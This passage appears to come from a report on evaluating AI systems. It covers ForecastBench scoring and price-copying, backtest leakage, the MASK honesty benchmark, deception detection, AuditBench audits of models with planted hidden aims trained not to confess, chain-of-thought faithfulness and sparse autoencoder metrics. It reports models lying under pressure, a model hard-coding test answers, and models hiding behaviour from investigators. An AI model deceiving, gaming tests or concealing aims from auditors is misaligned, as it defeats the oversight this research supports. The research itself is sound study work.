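Scoring forecasts against the market price gives a perfect score to a forecaster who copies the price and a worse score to one who knows the true probability. Scoring against outcomes reverses this ranking on average, but on a single question the copier still scores better whenever the event fails to happen, which is 20% of the time. The expected gap of 0.04 would reach twice its standard error only after about 64 independent questions like this one. Part of the price's appeal as a reference is that it is available immediately and doesn't depend on how the event happens to turn out.

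As with the claim checkers and the panel, the market price can rank forecasters correctly if their errors are unrelated to its errors, but a forecaster who has seen the price may copy those errors.

### How ForecastBench scores unresolved questions

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs ForecastBench, a benchmark that tests AI systems only on events that have not happened yet. Its market questions come from sites such as Metaculus and Polymarket. Its dataset questions follow templates, such as "Will this country have more protests next month than this month?"

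*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes the benchmark's original scoring rules. The benchmark compared each forecast on a market question with the crowd's forecast from the previous day until the question resolved, and with the outcome after that. The main leaderboard combined both kinds of score, but readers could sort it by whether questions had resolved.

Scoring forecasts against the latest market price is better than scoring them against the price at the time of the forecast. If news moves the market from 0.6 to 0.9, a forecaster who said 0.8 has a squared error of 0.01, and one who copied the earlier price has 0.09. But a copier has a perfect score until the price moves, and the benchmark gave many models the price in their prompts. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger report in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that GPT-4.5, then the best language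 model on market questions, mostly copied the price. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had seen, and 26 of 122 matched them exactly.

In 2025, FRI began adjusting scores for difficulty so that it could compare forecasters who had answered different questions. For market questions on the main leaderboard, the adjustment subtracts the market's Brier score from the forecaster's, so matching the market gives a score of zero and beating it gives a negative score.

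This calculation requires an outcome. In *The Copier Line* (2026), the pseudonymous analyst Dominus reproduced the superforecasters' published market score from 57 resolved questions alone. (Superforecasters are people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments.) Unresolved questions therefore no longer seem to count towards the market score. Epoch AI notes that the leaderboard shows market and dataset scores separately.

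In March 2026, the leaderboard also switched to the *Brier Index*, which is (1 − √Brier score) × 100%. Always forecasting 50% gives an index of 50%, and perfect foresight gives 100%. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds said in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* that the index was strictly proper, but the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) conceded that it is not after a reader questioned the claim. On a single question, someone who believes an event is 80% likely can expect an index of 68% by forecasting 80%, and 80% by forecasting 100%. The rankings are unaffected because FRI averages the Brier scores before taking the square root.

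### The latest ForecastBench results

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The p-value was 0.41 for the leading system, from Cassi AI, and between 0.14 and 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions. Dominus gives the August market scores as 76.6 for Cassi's system and 75.6 for the superforecasters.

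A high p-value doesn't show that two forecasters are equally good, and FRI says only that parity fits the results better than an AI lead does. The human forecasts are also old. The 39 superforecasters made them in July 2024, and the current AI systems answered different questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems keep improving while the human baseline stays the same. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but FRI also acknowledges that its extrapolation becomes less reliable over time, and it plans a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026.

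The published scores can also change without any change in the forecasts. In April 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* gave the superforecasters' market score as 80.3. By August, the score had fallen to 75.6. Dominus attributes the fall to the way FRI converts adjusted scores to the index. The conversion adds back the market's average error over all resolved questions, which had risen by 37% as harder questions entered the pool.

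Dominus also calculated that a forecaster who submitted the price in the prompt unchanged would score 70.9. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no better. FRI's own baseline runs had a median score of 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so those models would have scored higher by copying the price than by adjusting it.

In a stricter test, Dominus compared 527 entries with the price on the day forecasts were due, ten days newer than the price in the prompts. Of these, 442 were significantly worse than the price, and none was significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Without the correction, Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) beat the price. Dominus thinks it fair to omit the correction for these two because others had singled them out beforehand. This argument is weaker for Cassi's system because FRI had singled it out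 for its high score on largely the same questions.

Dominus wants FRI to show the copier's score on the leaderboard. This would help because the difficulty adjustment doesn't make copying less rewarding. *Beyond Brier* explains that subtracting the price's error from every forecaster's score on a question changes the scores but not their order.

### Consistency between related forecasts

An evaluator can also check whether a forecaster's probabilities are consistent with each other. If a model gives both main parties a 60% chance of winning the same US presidential election, at least one forecast must be wrong. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) developed ten such checks in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. They treat the forecasts as market prices and measure inconsistency by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting at those prices.

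To find out whether the checks predict accuracy, they tested eight language models from 2024, with and without step-by-step reasoning. They used 242 questions from Metaculus and Manifold and a separate set of 1,000 from news articles, all of which resolved after the models' training data ended. The table shows correlations between inconsistency and Brier score for four of the checks. A positive number means more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

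| Check | Rule | Forecasting-site questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | The probabilities of A and not-A add up to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | A reworded question gets the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Conjunction | The probability of "A and B" is possible given those of A and B | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten combined | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

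The conditional check's correlation of 0.92 is the highest of the 40 that the study reports for individual checks (ten checks, two sets of questions and two measures of inconsistency), so it would probably be lower for new forecasters. The combined correlations are only slightly higher than those between Brier scores and errors on MMLU, a general knowledge test, which were 0.55 and 0.38. Better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, so checking consistency may tell an evaluator little more than a test like MMLU would. With the second measure of inconsistency, the combined correlations were higher, at 0.85 and 0.66.

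Forecasts can be consistent with each other and still be inaccurate. In the market example, a forecaster who says 0.6 for the event and 0.4 for its opposite passes the negation check as well as one who says 0.8 and 0.2. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question satisfies seven of the ten rules. The conditional rule is one of the three that this forecaster violates, because 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5. That may be one reason the conditional rule predicts accuracy better.

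A developer who optimises for consistency may therefore gain nothing in accuracy. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts to satisfy certain consistency checks, the forecasts became more consistent on those checks but did not reliably improve on other checks or in accuracy. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) reports that a trained model improved an existing forecaster's Brier score from 0.152 to about 0.138. The aim was accuracy as well as consistency, so the gain is not evidence that consistency alone would help.

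### Predicting other experts' forecasts

In *reciprocal scoring*, forecasters predict what another group of skilled forecasters will say, and the closest prediction wins. The other group can answer within weeks, even if the event is decades away. If all the forecasters have the same evidence and expect each other to reason well, each forecaster's best prediction of the other group's answer is their own honest estimate of the event.

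The method fails when a forecaster knows something the others don't. A forecaster who has good reason to believe the probability is 0.8 but expects the other group to say 0.6 will score best by saying 0.6. As with the market price, the score rewards forecasters for agreeing with a common mistake.

In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen illustrate a related idea, *peer prediction*, with a puzzle. A circle of radius 1 rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3. How many times does it rotate? The correct answer is four, although three seems obvious. The question appeared in the 1982 SAT, the US college admission test, and the person who set it also got it wrong.

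An evaluator can ask each person for an answer and a prediction of what others will say. Someone who knows the answer is four can predict that most people will say three, but those people are unlikely to predict that anyone will say four. An evaluator who doesn't know the answer can therefore look for people who predict others' answers better than others predict theirs.

This works only if people answer honestly. If they know the scoring rule, they can predict others carefully but answer the puzzle at random, which makes them impossible to predict. Qiu and colleagues discuss a version that avoids this by rewarding an answer for how much it helps a third party predict the other answers. But this version gives people no reason to reveal information nobody else has, and they can still collude. A larger and more varied group makes both problems less likely, though the presentation calls such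 fixes "more like heuristics than robust solutions". Language models would not need to collude, since models that make the same mistakes can predict each other's wrong answers.

### Questions about past events

The fastest way to score forecasts against real outcomes is *backtesting*, in which a model forecasts past events that it should not know about. If information about the outcome reaches the model, the test partly measures memory or search rather than forecasting skill. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways this happens.

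The choice of questions can reveal their answers. Suppose a test in 2024 includes the question "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" If the question is known to have already resolved, a model can infer that the answer is "yes", because a "no" could not be confirmed until 2036. At least 3.8% of questions in one published dataset and 10% in another had this kind of flaw. Questions written from news articles can reveal their answers in a different way, because the news mostly reports things that happened. In one such dataset, even weak classifiers could answer over 80% of the yes/no questions correctly from patterns in the questions.

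Search engines also leak later information, even with a date limit. Some pages change without a new publication date, and the ranking of results can reflect later events. When the researchers searched for "wuhan" with a limit of December 2018, the results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the COVID-19 pandemic. A filter that removes pages containing later information would not correct the ranking of the remaining pages.

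A model's training data may include events after its official cutoff. GPT-4o has a stated cutoff of October 2023, and it first answered that it knew of no meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. This evidence is inconclusive because newspapers in October had discussed a possible November meeting, and the model might have guessed the day.

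Telling a model to ignore what it learned later doesn't solve the problem, because language models can't reliably tell whether they could have known something at an earlier date (*All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, 2026). The paper's method breaks a model's reasoning into separate claims, checks when each became available, and uses only verified claims in the final forecast.

Paleka and colleagues recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could be confirmed by the time of the test. They also suggest using search tools with reliable dates and asking about events after the model's release, or at least a few months after its stated cutoff. They show that leaks could have inflated published results, but they have no proof that this happened in any of them.

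To measure the effect, researchers would need to run the same system on past and future questions of the same kind. The published comparisons don't do this. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of recent analyses, describes a system that scored 0.108 in a backtest on two rounds of ForecastBench, slightly better than the superforecasters' 0.111. Its developers found leaks in 1.65% of search results. Their live test compared the system with market prices instead of superforecasters, and they said its 64 questions were too few to distinguish the system's accuracy from the market's. On assumptions like those in the market example, a test would need about 850 independent questions for a gap of 0.003 to reach twice its standard error. The review concludes that tests of parity with superforecasters have not yet been rigorous enough to rule out leaks or chance.

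Even a live test with real outcomes can mislead when many questions depend on one event. Suppose 100 questions all turn on an election that either party is equally likely to win. An honest forecaster answers 50% each time and scores 0.25, where lower is better. A forecaster who answers as if one party were certain to win scores either 0 or 1. That forecaster's expected score is 0.5, but half the time they top the leaderboard. Paleka and colleagues therefore recommend testing over several separate periods.

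### Forecasts that will not resolve for decades

Nobody can report a Brier score now for a question that resolves in 2060. An evaluator can report accuracy on questions that resolve sooner, but short-term skill may not carry over. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* points out that "predict no change" works well until something changes. If a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year, about 82% of decades will pass without one, and in those decades a forecaster who says 0% every year will score better than one who says 2%.

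There is little evidence about long-range accuracy. *Hurdles* cites a study in which experts forecasting slow changes in world politics had a Brier score of 0.07 after 25 years. Someone who knew only the base rate would get the same score on events that happen about 7.6% of the time, so the experts' score is hard to interpret without a simple baseline on the same questions.

ForecastBench asks for forecasts on each dataset question at up to eight horizons, from a week to ten years. Researchers will eventually be able to see how quickly accuracy declines at longer horizons, although the first ten-year questions do not resolve until 2034. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues have also published 3,000 consistency checks on questions that resolve by the end of 2028. Evaluators can score models on these checks now and later find out whether the more consistent models were also more accurate.

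Until then, the evaluator can publish the forecast, its date and the exact rule for resolving it, along with whatever indirect evidence there is. For an invented model, the report could read:

The model gives a 30% probability that the world's population will be lower in 2060 than in 2050. Its accuracy on questions this far ahead is unknown. On 800 questions that resolved within a year, its Brier score was 0.13, compared with 0.12 for the market price on the day of each forecast. Its forecasts violated a preset consistency threshold in 22% of 300 sets of related long-range questions. Twelve demographers who had not seen the model's answer gave a median forecast of 45%.

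## Testing honesty, hidden aims and stated reasoning

People may never find out what a model believes, what it aims at, or how it reached a conclusion, whereas they eventually find out whether a forecast event happened.

Suppose the claim checker marks a false claim about its developer's product as true. It may not know the claim is false, it may know but habitually accept confident statements, or its training may have given it an aim of protecting the developer. The verdict is the same in all three cases. If the checker also cites a source to explain its verdict, that source may have determined the verdict, or the checker may have reached the verdict some other way and written the explanation to fit. Specialists can establish that the verdict is wrong, but not why the checker gave it.

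### Why alignment research depends on proxies

*Alignment* research tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, that this research has to rely on proxies. They examine a plan in which AI agents do a growing share of the work of showing that the next generation of agents is safe. The most direct test would be to put a very capable system where it could cause serious harm and see what it does, but nobody can do that safely. Researchers instead use honesty tests, models with planted traits and signals from inside the model, then judge how much the results reveal about the system they care about. Bowkis and colleagues think people are systematically bad at that judgement.

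They also argue that the evidence is correlated. In their example, ten papers each suggest that a new agent is not *scheming* (pursuing a hidden goal). If all ten assume the same theory of how models behave, one mistake could undermine them all. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong in a way that would make every paper's result favourable even if the agent were scheming. Any number of such papers can then lower the odds of scheming by at most a factor of ten. AI agents that share training data and reviewers who share blind spots add further correlations. Some of these may go unnoticed until a model gains an ability that many papers had assumed it lacked.

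As Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge, human research has the same weaknesses, and other sciences still make progress because later results expose earlier mistakes. They argue that in alignment, the later result could be a catastrophe. This argument is less convincing for current models, whose misbehaviour they describe as often easy to catch, so developers can still learn from failures that do limited damage. Whether developers can keep doing so depends on whether mild failures come before serious ones. Bowkis and colleagues do not measure how correlated the evidence is, but they suggest testing whether agents can combine forecasts of related events with known outcomes.

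### How MASK compares statements with beliefs

Many tests that developers present as measures of honesty really measure accuracy, so a model can do better on them just by knowing more. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, tried to separate the two. Each of their 1,500 examples concerns a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The test has three steps:

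1. Give the model a prompt that creates a reason to say something false about the proposition.
2. Ask about the proposition three times without the pressure, plus two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. If the answers are inconsistent, record that the model has no belief.
3. Have an LLM judge work out which answer each response implies, then compare the answers automatically.

A statement counts as a lie if it contradicts the model's answer to the neutral questions. The actual poverty rate was 11.4%. A model that says 4% both when asked neutrally and under pressure is inaccurate but honest. A model that says 4% when asked neutrally and 11.4% under pressure has lied, even though 11.4% is correct.

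Ren and colleagues list lie rates for ten models, ranging from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Newer models have since replaced all ten. Across 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. This is good evidence of discriminant validity, because larger models should have scored higher on honesty if the test were really measuring knowledge.

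The honesty score is the share of examples without a lie, so a model that refused every question would score 100%. No model was explicitly honest in more than 46% of examples, so at least 27% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results must have been evasions, refusals or cases without a consistent belief.

The reference for honesty is the elicited belief, which can be wrong in two ways. If a model gives the same false answer with and without pressure, MASK counts it as honest, even if that answer isn't the model's real belief. If the pressure prompt changes what the model believes, MASK counts an honest answer as a lie. Ren and colleagues tried to prevent the second error by avoiding prompts that claim to offer new evidence. They also labelled 150 examples by hand, and the automatic results agreed with 86.4% of these labels. That comparison tests whether the judge classified the responses correctly,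 but not whether the answers given without pressure were the model's real beliefs.

*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) explains that the prompts in one of MASK's six categories privately give the model certain facts and encourage it to tell the user something else. This category uses those facts in place of an elicited belief, so an overall MASK score combines two references.

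### Why examples of deception are hard to label

A deception detector is meant to warn developers when a model is trying to create a false belief in order to achieve something. To test one, researchers need individual examples that they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't yet have such examples.

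One difficulty is telling strategic deception from habit. A dog that only wants to play may whine at the door because whining has worked before, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will conclude. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice is probably more like the dog, and a detector that catches it may miss a model that plans its deception. Researchers can test for strategy by changing what the model knows about its audience. If it keeps giving false answers to someone it knows won't believe them, it has probably just learned a habit.

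Role-play can also be mistaken for dishonesty. In one MASK prompt, the model is a secret service agent whom the president asks about a possible security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro falsely answered that everything was secure, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as if writing a scene in a novel. MASK would label this dishonest, although an author who writes a lying character isn't trying to fool the reader. Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would expect such prompts in real use. All except Gemma found most categories of MASK prompt much less plausible than prompts from real applications. The researchers note that the question itself may have led the models to doubt the prompts.

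A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and then found it very hard to make Gemini say otherwise. By contrast, telling Gemini to stop role-playing almost always made it drop the characters in MASK prompts. The researchers conclude that the Qwen prompt probably changed Gemini's belief about its identity, in which case its false claim to be Qwen was honest.

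Researchers could instead label an answer deceptive when the model writes in its reasoning that it intends to deceive. Smith and colleagues consider this sound for current models but incomplete. It labels a deceptive answer honest whenever the model doesn't write about the deception, so a detector that only searches the reasoning for talk of deception would get a perfect score. The score and its reference would again depend on the same text, as in Weon and Kang's study of refusals.

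These objections matter more for detectors than for MASK, which Ren and colleagues designed to measure an overall rate. Ren and colleagues also report that models acknowledge their lies when asked. This suggests that the models can tell the statements are false, but an actor would also admit that the lines in a play are untrue. A company deciding whether to let a model draft press releases needs to know how often its writing contradicts its other answers, whatever the model intends. MASK can't determine that intention, which someone worried about scheming would need to know.

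A result from MASK could read:

According to an LLM judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet contradicted the reference on 26.6% of 1,500 examples in which the prompt gave it a reason to lie. The reference was the model's own neutral answers, except in one category, where it was the facts in the prompt.

### Auditing models with planted traits

Researchers test methods of finding hidden aims by planting one in a model and checking whether investigators who haven't been told the aim can find it. In an auditing game that Anthropic published in 2025, three of four human teams found the planted aim, which was to exploit flaws in the model's training rewards. With only four teams, the 95% interval for the success rate runs from about 30% to 95%, and the organisers can't reuse a team that knows the answer.

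Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, replaced the human teams with an AI investigator so that they could repeat the test many times. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on chats that demonstrated it or on invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a milder method or a more robust one, which produced 56 models in total.

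The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An LLM judge counted the run as a success if at least one of the guesses was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the investigator 16 times on each model with each set of tools.

| Tools in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A helper model writes the openings of many texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
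| A helper model sets up many chats in which the target writes the user's messages | 53.2% |
| A helper model writes the first words of many of the target's replies | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Changing the target's internal activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The training method mattered as much as the tools. Averaged over all tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that were trained on documents and given the milder training against confession, but in only 22.2% on models that were trained on chats and given the more robust version. On this second group, no tool raised success by more than 2.1 percentage points over ordinary chat.

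All 56 models had a planted behaviour and the investigator knew there was one to find, so these figures are like sensitivities. They don't measure how often the investigator would raise a false alarm about a model with no hidden behaviour. The base model may also have had odd behaviours of its own, and the investigator would get no credit for finding one.

### Whether success carries over to unplanned traits

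A direct test would need a trait that arose on its own and researchers later confirmed, so most of the evidence is indirect. That evidence gives several reasons to doubt that the success rates would carry over.

Some tools succeed by detecting how the researchers planted the trait. The investigator rarely discovered the favouritism towards Anthropic's researchers through chat alone. When it had the model write users' messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, probably because its training data contained such users. A bias that arose without special training data might leave no such clue. Similarly, having the model continue texts worked best on models trained on documents, with success rates above 80%. Sheshadri and colleagues caution that planted traits may be easier to find than ones that emerge more diffusely, because narrow training changes a small, readable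 part of a model.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and Fornasiere (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested the effect of seven training methods on 61 small models. How easily interpretability tools found a trait depended strongly on the training method, even after the researchers allowed for how strongly the model showed the trait. Traits were often harder to find when the researchers mixed the data used to instil them into the model's normal training, which is more realistic than adding it afterwards.

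Planting a trait can also make an audit harder than it would be on a real product. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined 80 models that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden rule when answering yes-or-no questions, such as whether to buy a car. The training had damaged the models' general chat ability. When asked to explain a decision, a model might give no reason, so questioning it was of little use.

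Wang and colleagues also analysed 19 models based on those from the Lottery study. The *logit lens*, a common tool, was better at revealing the planted trait in models that stayed closer to the original in general ability. Szablewski and colleagues found that realistic models are harder to read, but they studied a different kind of realism. They varied how the trait entered the model, while Wang and colleagues measured how little else had changed. An unrealistic way of planting a trait can therefore make it too easy to find, while other changes to the model can make it too hard. Nobody can correct the success rate without knowing which effect is larger.

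Developers could get more direct evidence from flaws that users discover after a model's release. If they kept the original model, they could give it to investigators who had not heard of the flaw and see how many found it. Flaws that users notice are probably easier to find than hidden aims, so a high success rate would be weaker evidence than a low one.

The AuditBench result for ordinary chat could be reported like this:

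Researchers planted a behaviour in each of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. An AI investigator with ten guesses per run identified the planted behaviour in 35.5% of runs.

### Three measures of whether stated reasoning is faithful

Many models write out a *chain of thought* before they answer. Researchers call it *faithful* if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. They can't compare the two directly, so they change something and look at the effect.

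| Measure | What researchers change | When the reasoning counts as faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Hint mention | They add a hint that switches the model's answer to the hinted one | The reasoning mentions the hint |
| Filler tokens | They replace the reasoning with three dots | The answer changes |
| Unlearning | They train the model to forget one step of the reasoning at a time | The answer changes for at least one step |

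*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) compared these measures on three small models. Hint mention classed at least 80% of the chains of thought as unfaithful for every model, dataset and type of hint. The paper then applied the other two measures to these cases. For Llama 3.2 3B, at least half of the cases that could be tested passed the unlearning test. The ranking of models also depended on the measure. The two Llama models tended to do better on unlearning, while Gemma 3 4B did better on filler tokens.

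Some of this disagreement follows from the definitions. The unlearning test applies only when the model gives the same answer with and without its written reasoning. These are nearly the same cases that the filler test counts as unfaithful, because removing the reasoning doesn't change the answer.

Zaman and Srivastava argue that a chain of thought that omits the hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, since no short text can list everything that influenced an answer. As evidence, they sampled many chains of thought for each question. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 samples from Gemma mentioned it was close to 90%. But a model that mentions the hint in only 13% of samples would have an 89% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 independent samples. With hints hidden in metadata or formatting, extra samples hardly raised this chance.

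Whether the distinction matters depends on the purpose. A researcher who wants to know if the written steps contribute to the answer can accept an incomplete account. A monitor looking for improper influences on an answer usually sees one chain of thought, so it misses any influence that chain leaves out.

### Three classifiers for one measure

Researchers who all measure faithfulness by whether the chain of thought mentions a hint can still get different results. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, collected 10,276 cases from 12 open-weight models in which a hint had switched the model's answer to a wrong one. Young then classified every chain of thought in three ways. The overall faithfulness rate was 74.4% with a keyword search, 82.6% when three LLM judges also voted on the cases the search missed, and 69.7% with Claude Sonnet 4 as the only judge.

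| Model | Keywords | Keywords, then LLM panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5% | 98.9% (1st of 12) | 68.3% (7th) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.6% | 94.8% (4th) | 74.8% (5th) |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 66.5% | 71.9% (9th) | 81.0% (3rd) |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 26.5% | 37.1% (12th) | 39.7% (12th) |

The panel method and Sonnet disagreed most about hints that appealed to someone's opinion. In 883 of these 2,034 cases, only the panel method counted the reasoning as faithful, while in two cases only Sonnet did. In a typical chain of thought, the model writes that the professor suggested B, analyses the problem and says it also arrived at B. The keyword search finds the mention of the professor, so the case counts as faithful. But the text doesn't present the hint as a reason for the answer, which is what Sonnet was instructed to check.

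One method therefore measures whether a model mentions the hint, and the other whether it admits depending on it. The mix of hints may also explain part of the change in ranking. Each model's rate covers only the cases in which it followed a hint, so the rate of a model that often followed opinions would fall more with Sonnet as the classifier. Young had no human labels, so the study can't show which classifier applies its own definition more accurately.

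Young recommends reporting a range, such as 69.7% to 82.6%. Since the ends of that range measure different things, it seems better to report both figures and name what each one measures:

According to a keyword search and LLM panel, Qwen3.5-27B's written reasoning acknowledged the hint in 98.9% of 1,308 cases where a hint changed its answer. According to Claude Sonnet 4, the reasoning presented the hint as a reason for the answer in 68.3% of the same cases.

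### How other faithfulness measures compare

Other comparisons mostly suggest that faithfulness measures are not interchangeable. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) compares several of them with its own labels for individual chains of thought. On a set of logic questions, five measures that alter the question or the reasoning never exceeded a kappa of 0.30, and some did worse than chance. Inserting a mistake into the reasoning matched the labels best for three of the four models, but cutting the reasoning short did better for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

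A measure can rank models in the wrong order. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) tests a measure based on how much a model's answer shifts when researchers remove its chain of thought. A larger shift should mean that the model depends more on what it wrote. But of two models, the one that was more faithful by an outside criterion had the smaller shift.

*Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) reports experiments in which researchers trained three models to do better on particular measures of faithfulness. Training on measures that alter the model's parameters, such as unlearning, improved results on those measures and on ones that alter the text, such as filler tokens. Training on the text-altering measures improved results on the others only unevenly, so a developer who trained on one of them could report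 better faithfulness by that measure without improving it by others.

*The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) found much better agreement, with correlations of at least 0.67 between three measures. However, two of these are the changes in an answer's probability and in the logarithm of that probability, so, like the three rewards for 3D meshes, they aren't independent checks on each other.

### Proxy metrics for interpretability tools

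Tools that read a model's activations might avoid some of these problems, because they don't depend on what the model writes. A popular one, the *sparse autoencoder*, breaks the activations into a few active features, ideally one for each recognisable concept. Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so developers usually judge an autoencoder by how accurately it reconstructs the activations from only a few features. In theory, an autoencoder with unlimited features could reconstruct every activation perfectly with one feature at a time and still explain nothing, because it would have memorised every case.

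*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) evaluated more than 200 autoencoders on eight metrics, including several closer to practical uses. One design, called Matryoshka, did slightly worse than others on the usual proxies but much better at separating related concepts. A developer who relied on those proxies would have rejected it. On several of the practical tasks, simpler methods did better than any autoencoder.

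The new metrics are proxies too. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), Chanin, a co-author of SAEBench, audited six of its evaluations, including one added later, and recommends abandoning two. One tests whether removing a few features can correct a biased classifier, such as one that confuses profession with gender. The other tests whether removing the features for one category leaves other categories intact. At some settings, both scores fell as an autoencoder received more training, which would mean that untrained autoencoders are better. Matryoshka had led on both metrics, so the case for that design is now weaker, though it also led on others that held up better.

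To compare metrics against a known answer, Chanin used a synthetic model whose 16,384 features researchers had defined. As with a planted trait, the truth is known but the test is less realistic. Two of the six evaluations could not run on the model because they need real language.

The metrics were also poor at separating similar autoencoders. When Chanin compared very different designs, the metrics' rankings had an average correlation of 0.44, but for four variants of Matryoshka the correlation was 0.08. Seven of 34 metrics distinguished these variants better than chance, and four of the seven were the old reconstruction measures. These measures are the most reliable metrics available, but SAEBench had already shown that they can favour the wrong design.

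A more practical test is whether a tool helps an investigator find hidden behaviour. In AuditBench, sparse autoencoders helped little overall, but for one group of models they raised the number of runs in which the investigator found a bias against AI regulation from one to eight out of 16. In another case, the model had learned to pass impossible programming tests by writing the expected answers into its code. The autoencoder showed features related to competitive programming, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour.
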